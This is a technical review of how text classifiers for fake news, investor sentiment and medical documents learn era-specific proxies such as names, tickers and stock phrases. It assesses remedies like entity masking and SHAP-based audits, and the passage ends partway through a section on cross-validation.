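Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, found that 97% of the 29 items mentioning Donald Trump in a dataset of 2010–2017 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo were real. In 2018, only 33% of 144 were. The first sample is small, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The general rate of fakes can't explain it either, because the share of fake items in the whole dataset fell from 25% to 20% between the two periods. The change was even sharper for items mentioning Lionel Messi, from no fakes among 8 to 89% among 95.

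Their remedy, ENDEF, leaves the names in the text and trains two models together. One reads only the list of entities in an item. The other is the actual detector and reads the whole text. Each model returns a logit for "fake", *r*ₑ for the entity model and *r*ₚ for the detector, and the training prediction combines them:

ŷ = σ(α*r*ₚ + (1 − α)*r*ₑ)

The function σ converts a logit into a probability, and α is set to 0.8. Training minimises the error of this combined prediction plus 0.2 times the error of the entity model alone. After training, ENDEF drops the entity model and predicts σ(*r*ₚ).

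Suppose a real item mentions Trump, the detector is undecided (*r*ₚ = 0) and the entity model has already learned to associate the name with real news (*r*ₑ = −5). The combined logit is −1, which gives the item a 0.27 probability of being fake. Training adjusts each logit in proportion to the remaining error, so it adjusts the detector's by 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.22. Without the entity model, the error would be 0.50 and the adjustment more than twice as large. The detector therefore has less error to reduce by learning the name, although it can still learn it.

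The team added ENDEF to five existing detectors and tested them on Weibo posts and on GossipCop, an English dataset of celebrity news. The training data ended in 2017 and the test data came from 2018. The team also tested the detectors on ten months of 2021 data from their online system, but business rules allowed them to publish only relative changes for that test.

| Detector | Macro F1 on Weibo, without → with ENDEF | Macro F1 on GossipCop, without → with ENDEF | Relative change in macro F1, online |
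|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU (recurrent network) | 0.717 → 0.732 | 0.773 → 0.784 | +2.56% |
| EANN (trained to ignore the year) | 0.716 → 0.737 | 0.793 → 0.794 | +0.57% |
| BERT | 0.760 → 0.771 | 0.787 → 0.797 | +0.60% |
| MDFEND (several specialised networks) | 0.705 → 0.731 | 0.791 → 0.797 | +2.57% |
| BERT-Emo (BERT with emotion features) | 0.759 → 0.773 | 0.791 → 0.801 | +0.68% |

The offline gains, averaged over ten runs, are small but mostly statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gains are smaller on GossipCop because its articles are about five times as long, so a detector has more evidence besides the names. Only 774 of the 31,751 online items were fake. They deployed the best detector, BERT-Emo with ENDEF, in their system, and *Bridging Thoughts and Words* (2025) still lists ENDEF among its baselines.

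Two features of the offline test may make ENDEF look better than it would in practice. The validation data used to decide when to stop training also came from 2018, whereas a deployed system has no labelled data from the future. The method also deletes or masks random words and entities during training, and the team did not report how much of the gain came from that alone. They also did not report results for the items that mention Trump or Messi, where relying less on names should make the most difference.

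### Changed content and a changed share of fakes

A lower score on later posts can have causes other than outdated names. In *Temporal Generalizability in Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, Stepanova and Ross (2023) tried to separate two such causes, a change in what people post and a change in the share of fakes. They used Fakeddit, which has about 650,000 Reddit posts from 2008 to 2019 with both a title and an image. Each post has its forum's label, so every post from a satire forum counts as fake.

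Replacing a random split with a temporal one of the same size lowered macro F1 from 0.85 to 0.78 for two classes (true and fake) and from 0.60 to 0.52 for six. A two-class model was then trained on posts up to May 2017 and tested on five later windows. Each test was repeated with posts sampled to keep the classes balanced, so that a change in accuracy could only come from the content.

| Test window | Share of fakes | Accuracy | Accuracy, balanced classes |
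|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 – April 2018 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| May – September 2018 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| September 2018 – February 2019 | 41% | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| February – July 2019 | 37% | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| July – November 2019 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The accuracy of 0.82 in the first window was only 6 points above the 0.76 that calling every post fake would have scored. From the first window to the last, accuracy dropped by 42 points on the actual mix of posts but by 18 points on balanced classes. Changed content therefore explains part of the decline, probably the smaller part.

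Stepanova and Ross also tried to isolate the effect of the class mix with a dummy classifier that assigns labels at random, in the same proportions as the training data. Its reported scores don't fit that description. To score 0.76 in the first window, it would have had to label nearly every post fake, but then it would have scored about 0.31 in the last window instead of the reported 0.47. The balanced test is therefore more reliable evidence.

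Even that test doesn't show that the same communities changed what they wrote about, because forums came and went, each with its own style and label. One forum consists of posts generated by GPT-2, which did not exist before 2019. The window with the sudden drop contains only 2.5% of the posts, compared with 14% in the next window, which suggests a change in how the data were collected. Stepanova and Ross say they could not analyse the decline further because they didn't know what their models had learned.

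### A topic label that responds to "racism"

Training on old news can distort a classifier's topic labels as well as its verdicts. *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI* (Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues, 2025) examines a classifier that assigns subject labels to articles and was trained on the New York Times Annotated Corpus, which covers 1987 to 2007. One of the labels is "blacks", an outdated term that the newspaper's staff attached to 22,332 articles.

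The team used LIME to find which words influenced the label's score. They took 20 articles that scored above 0.2 for the label from each of four collections (two from the training corpus and two from news sites in April 2023) and ran the classifier on 1,000 altered versions of each article. Words such as "racism", "racial", "minorities", "Hispanic" and "women" raised the score. Terms for Asian Americans, Jewish people and LGBTQ people were not among the influential words.

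Next, they chose eight recent articles by hand. A Fox News article about discrimination against Asian Americans during the pandemic scored 0.35 for "blacks", mainly because it contained the word "racism". A CNN article on the same subject scored 0.04. In the older corpus, "racism" was presumably a fairly good cue for coverage of Black Americans, but it became less reliable as newspapers reported more on other groups.

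The classifier also missed new vocabulary. Three of four articles about the Black Lives Matter movement scored between 0.65 and 0.77, with "Black" as the most influential word. The fourth scored 0.02 because it mostly used the acronym "BLM". Masking would not help here because it only hides words, and the classifier needs to be trained on a new one.

Eight hand-picked articles can show that such errors occur but not how common they are. The team did not test a remedy. Replacing "BLM" with "Black Lives Matter" and rerunning the classifier would be an easy way to check their explanation of the missed article.

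### What SHAP would add

Only Bhargava et al. used attributions. Murayama et al. and Zhu et al. counted words, and Stepanova and Ross compared only scores. Word counts don't show which proxies a classifier learned to rely on. For example, Trump's name appeared in only 29 of the roughly 10,000 Weibo items from before 2018, so a detector trained on them may have learned little about it.

Researchers could settle this by using SHAP to explain the detector's predictions for the same 2018 items with and without ENDEF. If the original detector had learned the old association, the name would push its predictions towards "real", and under ENDEF the name's attribution should be closer to zero. If the attribution barely changed, the improvement probably came from something else, such as the random masking of words during training. Researchers would have to add up the attributions of "Donald", "Trump"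 and "president", because SHAP can divide a single effect among them.

SHAP would also show whether WikiD removes the shortcut or transfers it from one president to the next. Obama's name was associated with fake headlines in MultiFC, and Trump's with fake posts in Constraint. WikiD gives both men the same label, "President of the United States", so a classifier could learn to treat news about presidents as fake, which would improve its accuracy on Constraint for the wrong reason. This can't explain most of the gain, because deleting names or replacing them with type labels did nearly as well in that test without naming any office. But a large attribution for the presidential label would mean that some of the bias remained and could cause errors in a period with more accurate news about the president.

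### When a name carries information

Masking can make a true claim and a false one identical. "Barack Obama signed the Affordable Care Act" is true, and the same sentence about Donald Trump is false. WikiD turns both into a sentence about the President of the United States, so a classifier must give them the same probability. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, similarly note that nobody can check the claim that "the senator" said the earth is flat without knowing which senator.

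How much this matters depends on what the detector can do with a name. A small classifier that sees only a headline can hardly check who signed a law, so it mostly uses names as proxies. This may be why WikiD lowered the score by just 0.6 points on the random split of MultiFC. A system that searches for evidence needs the names to find it. Thibault and colleagues had people and a language model judge claims from 29 datasets and concluded that at least half could not be assessed without a search.

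Consistent renaming is a better test than masking for systems that receive evidence. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces a name such as "Trump" with an invented one such as "Wannetta" in the claim, the evidence and the background text. The evidence still supports or contradicts the claim as it did before, so the verdict should stay the same. To measure how far a model relies on memorised facts about the names, the paper multiplies the share of verdicts that change by the loss in performance.

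The share of changed verdicts is more useful on its own for judging whether a model relies on names. If renaming corrects as many verdicts as it makes wrong, accuracy stays the same and the product is zero, no matter how many verdicts changed. Some verdicts may also change because an invented name is unusual, so the test should include a comparison in which one ordinary name replaces another.

### Detectors across datasets and periods

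These shortcuts still work on many datasets. Thibault and colleagues tested for them with classifiers given only the 40 most frequent words in a dataset, or only the date of each item. The words alone predicted the label suspiciously well in 12 datasets. In one of them, TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labelled false, and the labels vary more only for tweets about Trump. The date alone was a strong predictor in several datasets, including the widely used Twitter15 and Twitter16.

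A name can become a sign of a particular label when researchers label whole events instead of single posts. According to *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022), the actor Paul Walker's name became a strong sign of a true story in this way.

A classifier's score on one dataset is a poor guide to its performance on others. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, trained BERT on ISOT, whose real articles all come from Reuters. The model scored a macro F1 of 0.999 on other ISOT articles but only 0.354 and 0.224 on two other datasets. A model trained on 2019 news from the NELA-GT collection fell from 0.787 to 0.613 on the 2020 edition. That drop reflects more than the passage of time, because the 2020 edition also covers about twice as many sources and has a much larger share of articles labeled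 fake.

Classifier performance seems to drop less over time when the publishers stay the same. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, combined 4.2 million NELA articles from 2017 to 2022 and measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The coefficient fell from 0.46 on the training year to 0.33 on other years. Models trained on 2020, 2021 or 2022 did about equally well on all three years. The drop was much larger when the training data contained no right-leaning outlets, from 0.56 on familiar outlets to 0.19 on right-leaning ones.

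Verhoeven and colleagues found no loss in performance on COVID-19 articles when they left articles about the pandemic out of the training data. This is good evidence that a new event doesn't necessarily make a detector perform worse, but the training data still contained other articles from the pandemic years. A detector trained only on earlier news might have done worse.

Language models that classify articles without task-specific training avoid the proxies of any one labelled dataset, but they have not clearly outperformed trained classifiers. In Verhoeven and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.25, lower than the trained detector scored on unfamiliar years. In Kishi and colleagues' tests, a Llama 3.1 model beat BERT on some unfamiliar datasets but was no better overall than BERT trained on the large NELA-GT collection. Both Llama models are small and old by 2026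 standards, and their pretraining data may have included some of the test articles.

Giving a model dated evidence changes the task more fundamentally. Xu and colleagues asked 18 language models to label 4,392 claims about news from November 2025 as real, fake or ambiguous. The best model was right about 82% of the time with evidence dated up to three days after the event. When the evidence ended three days before the event, no model exceeded 56%, because the models had to guess how the story would turn out. A language model wrote the claims from news reports and people checked them, so the fakes may be easier or harder to spot than real rumours.

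## Investor posts in which company names predict sentiment

Investors' mood about a company can change within weeks, so a classifier trained on their posts may learn to treat the company's name as a sign of optimism shortly before that optimism ends. Guo, Hu and Yang (2023), in *Predict the Future from the Past?*, studied this problem on StockTwits, a social network for investors. Masking names had slightly improved fake-news detectors on later news, but when Guo and colleagues masked the tokens whose importance varied most from month to month, their classifiers got worse.

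### The posts and their labels

The team collected 418,893 posts from 2014 to 2016 that their writers had tagged as bullish (expecting a price rise) or bearish (expecting a fall). Because these tags are the labels, the classifier has to recognise the writer's stated opinion rather than forecast the price. A bullish post is still correctly labelled if the share later loses half its value.

The opinions move with the market, though. The rank correlation between the monthly proportion of bullish posts and the stock's monthly return was 0.46 for posts that mention Tesla and 0.40 for those that mention Apple. A model trained on posts from a good month for Tesla can therefore learn to associate the name with bullish posts, and then misclassify bearish ones from a bad month.

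### Three ways to train on past months

Guo and colleagues divided the posts by month and trained a model for each month. They tested each model on held-out posts from the same month and posts from the next month. The table shows the results for BERT under three training strategies. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and averages the scores for bullish and bearish posts.

| Strategy | Training in each month | F1, same month | F1, next month | Drop |
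|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data, new model | A fresh model learns from all posts so far | 67.4 | 66.2 | 1.2 |
| New data, new model | A fresh model learns from this month's posts only | 72.5 | 67.8 | 4.7 |
| New data, old model | Last month's model continues training on this month's posts | 79.1 | 75.8 | 3.3 |

The team also tested a logistic regression, a recurrent network and two BERT variants, RoBERTa and FinBERT (which was pretrained on financial text). Every trained model did worse on the next month under every strategy. The averages cover 35 pairs of months, and 34 months appear on both sides of the comparison, so the drop can't be due to the later months being harder. Most of the drop came from bearish posts, which were less common. When BERT was updated monthly, its F1 fell from 65.1 to 59.5 on bearish posts and from 93.1 to 92.1 on bullish ones.

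The model updated monthly scored almost 10 points higher on the next month than the one trained on all past data, and that score is what matters to someone using the model. Guo and colleagues call training on all past data the most robust strategy because it gave the smallest drop, but a model can have a small drop because it never learned much about the current month.

BERT's low score when trained on all past data is also odd. In the same-month test, training on all past posts instead of one month's raised the recurrent network's score from 67.5 to 73.6 but lowered BERT's from 72.5 to 67.4. More data shouldn't normally lower BERT's score, so the training settings may be responsible. If so, the comparison is weaker evidence about the value of old posts than it seems.

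GPT-3.5, given only two labelled examples in its prompt, scored 66.4 on the same month and 67.5 on the next. It could learn little about patterns specific to one month from two posts, and its pretraining data covered the whole period.

### Measuring the shift between months

To check whether the drop was larger when word meanings or associations changed more, the team calculated a shift score for each pair of neighbouring months:

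shift = Σᵥ pₜ(*v*) × KL[ pₜ(*y*|*v*), pₜ₊₁(*y*|*v*) ]

Here pₜ(*v*) is the frequency of token *v* in month *t*, and pₜ(*y*|*v*) gives the shares of bullish and bearish labels among posts with that token. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares stay the same and grows as they move apart. If a token's bullish share is *p* in one month and *q* in the next, the divergence is

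*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

If the bullish share for "tesla" falls from 80% to 60%, this comes to about 0.09, while a fall from 80% to 78% gives about 0.001. The sum therefore depends mainly on large changes in common tokens.

The rank correlation between this score and the drop in F1 was 0.385 for BERT, 0.345 for RoBERTa and 0.281 for FinBERT. The FinBERT correlation was not statistically significant. With so few months, the 95% confidence interval for BERT runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.65, so the relation probably exists but could be weak.

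The score also doesn't separate changes in how particular words are used from changes in the general mood. If investors become more pessimistic about everything, the bullish share falls for "tesla", "the" and "today" alike. Subtracting the change in the overall bullish share before comparing tokens would help separate the two.

### Tickers among the heaviest words

For evidence of proxies, Guo and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to word counts and listed the 30 words with the largest coefficients, ignoring the sign. About ten are plausible trading or sentiment words, such as "bulls", "bears", "dump", "squeeze" and "dilution". Sixteen look like company names, ticker symbols or pieces of them:

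- "Caterpillar", "kellogg" and "owens" are company names, and "advanced" and "devices" probably come from Advanced Micro Devices.
- "Nakd", "ptx", "imnp" and "plx" look like tickers.
- "Incbr", "incbry" and four similar strings look like "Inc" run together with a ticker after the punctuation was lost.

The fused strings probably come from posts in a fixed format. If an automated account wrote them, the classifier may have learned to recognise the account, much as a fake-news detector recognises a publisher.

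For rare words, ranking by these coefficients is nearly the same as ranking by mean absolute SHAP value in the posts that contain them. If "nakd" has a coefficient of 3 and occurs once in every 1,000 posts, Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models gives it an attribution of 3 × (1 − 0.001) = 2.997 on the logit scale in a post that uses it once. But removing "nakd" could change at most one prediction in 1,000, so the word could account for very little of the drop in F1.

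The list has other limits as evidence for era-specific proxies. It comes from one model of the whole dataset, so it doesn't show whether any word's link with sentiment changed over time. Neither "apple" nor "tesla" is on it. BERT, which can use context, may also rely less on names than a model that only counts words.

Classifying each post with and without the company's name would test BERT directly. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) makes this comparison for prompted language models, defining bias as the sentiment score with the name minus the score without it. Repeating the test with each month's BERT would show whether the effect of a name changes with sentiment toward the company.

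### Masking the most volatile tokens

Guo and colleagues adapted the cross-dataset test from Wang and colleagues, treating each month as a dataset. They measured a token's importance in a post by multiplying its average attention score by the model's probability for the label it predicted. They averaged this importance over each month's posts from January 2014 to June 2015, excluding tokens that occurred fewer than ten times in a month. They classified the 250 tokens whose monthly importance had the largest standard deviation as spurious. They then masked these tokens in the posts from July 2015 to December 2016, in both training and testing, and trained new models with monthly updates.

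The table gives F1 on the next month, with the drop from same-month F1 in brackets. The scores without a remedy are higher than those given earlier because they cover only the second half of the data.

| Remedy | BERT | RoBERTa | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.07 (2.05) | 80.25 (1.62) | 75.44 (2.01) |
| Masking volatile tokens | 75.87 (2.18) | 79.14 (1.98) | 74.49 (2.08) |
| Counterfactual posts | 74.88 (2.02) | 77.59 (2.09) | 72.02 (1.91) |
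| Combining recent models | 78.70 (1.42) | 80.61 (1.26) | 76.09 (1.36) |

Masking lowered the next-month scores of all three models, by 2.2 points for BERT and about 1 point for the others. BERT's drop increased from 2.05 to 2.18 points, a change too small to mean much by itself.

### Why masking may have hurt

Masking the tokens lowered BERT's score by 2.1 points on the same month and 2.2 on the next, and the other models' losses were similarly balanced. The masked tokens therefore seem to have been about as useful a month later. If they had become misleading by then, masking them should have raised the next-month score. Some may have been ordinary sentiment words. Others may have been names whose link with sentiment usually lasted longer than a month, in which case a monthly update could correct the link before it did much harm.

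Both explanations are plausible because of how the team chose the tokens. Attention has no sign, so the importance score can miss a complete reversal in a token's role. Suppose "tesla" always receives 10% of the attention. Its importance is 0.09 whether the model is 90% sure that a post is bullish or 90% sure that it is bearish. Signed SHAP values from each month's model would reveal such a reversal.

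The standard deviation also tends to be higher for tokens with high average importance. A sentiment word with an average importance of 0.10 that varies by 10% has a standard deviation of 0.01, while a ticker with an average of 0.01 that varies by 50% has a standard deviation of 0.005, so the team would have masked the sentiment word first. Dividing each standard deviation by the token's average importance would reduce this problem, but it would also rank rare tokens with noisy averages higher.

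The list was also out of date because it ended in June 2015. It couldn't include a company that investors began to discuss in 2016, and some of the masked names may have had a stable link with sentiment by then.

Part of the loss may come from a difference in training period rather than from masking the tokens. The masked models started training in July 2015, and the paper does not specify whether the unmasked ones did too. If the unmasked models started in January 2014, they had 18 more months of training. The experiment also does not test the effect of masking 250 random tokens of similar frequency.

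Names can also help a model interpret the rest of a text. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 employees. The layoffs suggest deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may suggest good cost control at a profitable technology company. Replacing the name and the number with placeholders makes the two companies' announcements identical.

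GPT-4o-mini estimated the risk of a credit downgrade from transcripts of companies' conference calls with investors. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised what happened next. Scores from the original transcripts predicted downgrades better than scores from anonymised ones. In a regression with both kinds of score, the anonymised ones added nothing significant. Keeping either the numbers or the names of companies and people in the anonymised transcripts recovered more of the lost information than keeping place names did.

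This is good evidence that masking names can remove useful information, but it applies only partly to StockTwits. Knowing a company's finances helps predict a downgrade, but is less helpful for recognising whether an investor is optimistic, especially when the investor says so in the post. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) points out that a model's general knowledge of a company can also interfere with its assessment of a text's sentiment, so a name could make the classification more or less accurate.

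### Counterfactual posts and combined models

Counterfactual augmentation adds altered copies of posts to the training data. Guo and colleagues started with the 1,000 words that received the most attention. They classed a word as causal if a post without it was almost identical in meaning to another post with the opposite label. They then replaced 434 such words with their antonyms and reversed the labels of the altered posts. This should teach the model to rely more on words like "strong" and "weak" than on the words around them.

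Replacing words with antonyms lowered BERT's next-month F1 by 3.2 points and hardly changed the drop. One likely reason is that replacing a single word doesn't always reverse an opinion, so some of the new labels were probably wrong. Tickers have no antonyms, so the method could weaken their influence only indirectly, by showing the model the same ticker with both labels.

The team's own method leaves the classifier and the words unchanged. It adds a small network trained to detect posts that the current model will get wrong because it is out of date. The network trains on later posts that the model from their own month classified correctly, and learns which of these an older model got wrong. If the network flags a new post, a linear regression combines the predictions of the last three monthly models. Otherwise, the method uses the current model's prediction alone.

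This raised BERT's next-month F1 from 78.07 to 78.70 and reduced the drop to 1.42. The detector found 86% of the posts it was meant to find, but only 23% of its flags were correct, so most posts sent to the combined models didn't need special treatment.

The drop is smaller partly because the team applied the method only to next-month posts. The same-month score stayed at 80.13, so any gain on the next month reduced the drop by the same amount. Averaging several models often improves predictions even when nothing has changed over time. Comparing the method with a plain average of the three models on both months would show whether the detector and the regression help with temporal shift in particular.

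### Newer tests on financial text

There appears to be no direct replication of the masking experiment, but newer studies show that the size of the temporal problem depends heavily on the label. *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (Xue, Guesmi and colleagues, 2026) examined classifiers that predict price movements from news and found that their reported gains depend critically on whether the split is random or chronological. With a chronological split, only news about mergers and acquisitions gave a positive result, a Matthews correlation of 0.138. The correlation fell to 0.068 when the validation data was added to the training data, and the signal did not carry over to US news from 2009 to 2020.

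In contrast, *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) found almost no difference between temporal and random splits for classifiers that identify news about economic policy uncertainty. Longformer, a language model for long texts, had an F1 of 77.1 on articles from 2006 to 2012 under a temporal split and 76.7 under a random split. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 77.2 and 77.5. The test articles differed between the splits, so small differences mean little. The scores may be stable because what counts as an article about policy uncertainty changes much less than investors' mood or the market's reaction to news.

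Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Semantic Shift in Financial NLP*, report a much larger effect. They predicted next-day returns from news in four periods, training and testing separately within each. DistilBERT's mean squared error rose from 2.8 before the pandemic to 41 in early 2020, while a recurrent network's rose only from 3.1 to 3.7. But the early 2020 test data probably fall in the March crash, when prices often moved several percent in a day. A typical error of 6.4 percentage points, the square root of 41, is unsurprising in such a market, and the recurrent network's typical error of 1.9 points is harder to explain. The study did not use SHAP, so it can't show whether particular words caused the errors.

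Regular retraining has the most encouraging results of any remedy, although the evidence comes from simulated trading. *FinSMART* (2026) retrained a sentiment model every six months on a growing collection of articles, which raised the cumulative return from 265% to 406%. The retrained versions had more articles as well as newer ones, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the articles being more recent.

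*Can News Predict the Direction of Oil Price Volatility?* (Hashami and Maldonado, 2025) compared SHAP values across periods for a classifier that used headlines to predict whether the oil price would fluctuate more the next day. "Economic" ranked highly early in the pandemic, and "import", "Angola" and "Malaysia" ranked highly during the war in Ukraine. The researchers computed SHAP values for the dimensions of a numerical representation of the news and then distributed them over the words in each article, so a word that looks era-specific could rank highly because of the articles it appeared in, even if removing it would not change the prediction. The words may not have added much, since the best text model was 71.4% accurate and one that used only the number of news items reached 70.5%.

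Computing time may be one reason why token-level comparisons are rare. *GroupSHAP-Guided Integration of Financial News Keywords and Technical Indicators* (2025) reports that computing SHAP values for about 320 features, mostly news keywords and price indicators, took 163 minutes per training window. Combining the features into five groups cut this to 25 minutes. Five groups are too few to isolate a single ticker, but grouping each company's name, ticker and products together would suit an audit of investor posts.

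Two papers have used SHAP on large samples of StockTwits posts, but to explain classifiers of emotion. *Investor Emotions and Earnings Announcements* (2020) computed word-level values for 100,000 posts and used them to trace some of the misclassifications of a similar model trained on Twitter. *EmTract* (2021) did the same kind of analysis with DistilBERT on 10,000 posts, averaging each word's values over the whole sample. For a model trained on bullish and bearish labels, averaging the values by month would show which tickers switched from predicting one label to predicting the other.

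## Trial abstracts, surgical notes and psychiatric referrals

Some medical text classifiers reproduce an expert's verdict, name a procedure that has already taken place or predict a doctor's decision, rather than predict what will happen to a patient. The type of label affects how much a classifier has to rely on proxies. A surgeon's note describes the operation, so it contains plenty of valid words for identifying it. A referral note is written before the psychiatrist's decision and may contain little that bears on it.

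### Judging trials from their abstracts

McMaster University's Premium Literature Service (PLUS) selects new medical studies for clinicians. Its staff read each report in full and rate it as rigorous or not. To pass, a treatment trial must have assigned participants at random, assessed at least ten people per group, followed up at least 80% of participants, measured a clinically important outcome and planned any subgroup analysis in advance. The label is therefore a category assigned by experts, and no later event can prove it right or wrong.

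In *Benchmarking domain-specific pretrained language models to identify the best model*, Zhou, Parrish and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to reproduce these ratings from titles and abstracts alone. An abstract may not mention the follow-up rate or whether subgroups were planned, so some reliance on other words as proxies is hard to avoid.

The team randomly split 53,219 articles from 2003 to 2023 into training (80%), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets. They also tested the models on articles from 2024 and on Clinical Hedges, a database of articles from 2000. The table shows the results for the best version of BioLinkBERT, a BERT-style model pretrained on biomedical papers. The last column gives the Brier score for always predicting the share of rigorous articles in each set.

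| Test set | Articles | Rigorous | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score, constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2023, held out | 5,322 | 59.5% | 0.947 | 0.087 | 0.241 |
| 2024 | 1,011 | 56.9% | 0.889 | 0.134 | 0.245 |
| 2000 (Clinical Hedges) | 6,572 | 24.1% | 0.882 | 0.180 | 0.183 |

The model still ranked the articles from 2000 fairly well, but its probabilities were hardly better than a constant prediction. It predicted far more rigorous articles than there were, because Clinical Hedges covers whole journals while PLUS filters out many weak studies. When the team randomly removed non-rigorous articles until 60% of the set was rigorous, the Brier score improved to 0.147. The AUROC stayed at 0.883, so the class mix doesn't explain the weaker ranking.

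The team suspects that the structure and complexity of medical writing have changed. The rating rules also differed, since Clinical Hedges didn't require ten participants per group or a clinically important outcome. A trial with eight patients per group could therefore count as rigorous in Clinical Hedges but not in the other database. This is concept drift caused by a change in the label's definition, and masking words would not fix it.

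The drop in 2024 is more surprising because those articles appeared just after the training period. COVID-19 may have contributed. PLUS normally covers about 120 selected journals, but from 2020 to 2023 it also included COVID-19 studies from all other journals. If those studies were less often rigorous, the model could have learned to treat "COVID-19" as a sign of weak methods, and that association would have weakened once the wider collection ended. Comparing the share of rigorous articles among COVID-19 studies before and after the end of 2023 would test this. Measuring the model's performance on the held-out articles by year would show whether recent articles were already harder to classify before 2024.

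### Which words the SHAP values highlighted

In *Understanding How a Language Model Assesses the Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Zhou, Afzal and colleagues applied SHAP's Partition explainer to a BioLinkBERT model with an AUROC of 94%. They explained its predictions for the validation and test articles, the 2024 articles and Clinical Hedges, which together contain 6.2 million words. They summed the SHAP values of each word's pieces and averaged the results for each word that occurred at least 100 times.

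"Nonrandomized" had a mean SHAP value of −0.0251, in line with the rating criteria. "Noninferiority", which describes trials designed to show that one treatment is not much worse than another, had a value of +0.0090. Such trials usually need careful planning. But "tiotropium", an inhaled drug for chronic lung disease, had a value of +0.0057, although a drug's name has no bearing on a trial's rigor. The team infers that tiotropium trials tended to get higher ratings, and calls the model's use of the word a degree of overfitting.

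The average SHAP value for "tiotropium" is per occurrence, so the word's total influence on an abstract may be larger. Three mentions at the average value would add 0.017, nearly twice as much as one mention of "noninferiority".

These averages don't show whether the same words mattered in 2000, in 2003–2023 and in 2024, because the team pooled all four sets. The 2024 articles make up less than 6% of the pool, so a change in a word's role that year would hardly affect its average. "Tiotropium" could be a lasting proxy, if the companies that test the drug always run careful trials, or an era-specific one, if the link comes from a few large trials in certain years. Averaging the existing SHAP values by year and comparing them with the ratings of tiotropium trials would help distinguish the two.

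*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients in a smaller study of a similar model. The team sampled 40 articles from each of the five sets, including the training set, and deliberately chose many that were hard for the model to classify. The two methods' attributions had a correlation of only 0.37, but the methods were about equally good at finding influential tokens, judging by how much the prediction changed when the team masked the top-ranked ones.

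Among tokens that occurred at least ten times, both methods ranked words about study design highly, such as "cohort", "pilot", "randomly" and "blind". When rarer tokens were included, the top ones mostly concerned study design, topic or year. A year is an obvious candidate for an era-specific proxy, but the evidence is weak because some of these top tokens occurred only once in the sample.

The Partition explainer also made only 86 masked versions of a 512-token text. Each split of a group of tokens takes two new model runs, so 86 runs can divide the text into at most about 43 groups, averaging 12 tokens each. The explainer could therefore have credited a year with a neighbouring word's effect. Replacing the years in these 200 abstracts and rerunning the classifier would test this with little compute.

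The team also tested whether GPT-4o could replace SHAP. GPT-4o chose which tokens to mask, received the classifier's new predictions and then estimated every token's attribution. Masking GPT-4o's top-ranked tokens changed the predictions about an eighth as much as masking SHAP's. GPT-4o also counted "pilot" in favour of rigour, contrary to both the rating criteria and SHAP. A newer language model might do better, but an auditor would have to check its attributions in the same way.

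### Stock sentences in surgical notes

Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing for Automated Classification of Cleft and Craniofacial Procedures*, trained a classifier to sort surgical notes for children with a cleft lip or palate by type of operation. The hospital's cleft team coordinator assigned the labels, and a senior surgeon settled the doubtful cases. Billing codes would have been a poor substitute. The 105 bone grafts in the data had six codes: three for palate repairs, two for cleft lip repairs and only one for a bone graft.

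The data consist of 630 notes about 311 patients at Duke University Hospital, written between 2016 and 2024. For each type of operation, the team trained a random forest on word frequencies. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.93 and a macro F1 of 0.84. Most of the influential words were surgical terms, but "wish proceed" and "take operative" also ranked high.

The fragment "take operative" comes from the way the team prepared the text, since nobody writes it in a surgical note. For example, it could come from a note containing the invented sentences "The family wishes to proceed. The patient was taken to the operative suite."

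1. Reducing words to their base forms turns "wishes" into "wish", "was" into "be" and "taken" into "take".
2. Removing punctuation and stop words such as "the" and "to" leaves "family wish proceed patient take operative suite".
3. Counting single words and pairs of neighbours produces "wish proceed" and "take operative", as well as "proceed patient", which joins the end of one sentence to the start of the next.

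These steps make stock sentences easier for a classifier to use. "Wishes to proceed", "wished to proceed" and "wish to proceed" all become the same word pair, so their counts combine into one strong feature. The steps also make that feature harder for an auditor to recognise without searching the original notes for the sentences behind it. The team also removed all numbers, so the classifier cannot use a year directly, but it can still use the wording of a particular year's template.

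Cox and colleagues did not use SHAP. They say their importance scores are based on model coefficients, but a random forest has none. They probably mean the forest's built-in importance, which measures how much splitting on a feature helps the trees separate the training notes. That score has no sign, so it wouldn't show whether "wish proceed" counts for or against a type of operation. It also describes the whole model rather than its prediction for any one note.

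Consent wording could help identify an operation if the model partly learned the phrasing of particular surgeons or of the hospital, as Cox and colleagues suggest it may have. More than half of the 958 procedures in the notes belong to the "other" class, which includes eye surgery, neurosurgery and heart surgery. If the cleft surgeons habitually write that the family wishes to proceed and the heart surgeons don't, the phrase helps to separate their notes even though it describes neither operation.

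### Why cross-validation can't date a phrase

The team evaluated the main classifier with five-fold cross-validation, dividing the notes into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. They kept all notes about the same patient in one part, so the model could not do better on the test by recognizing details that recur in a child's notes. But they did not separate the parts by date or surgeon.

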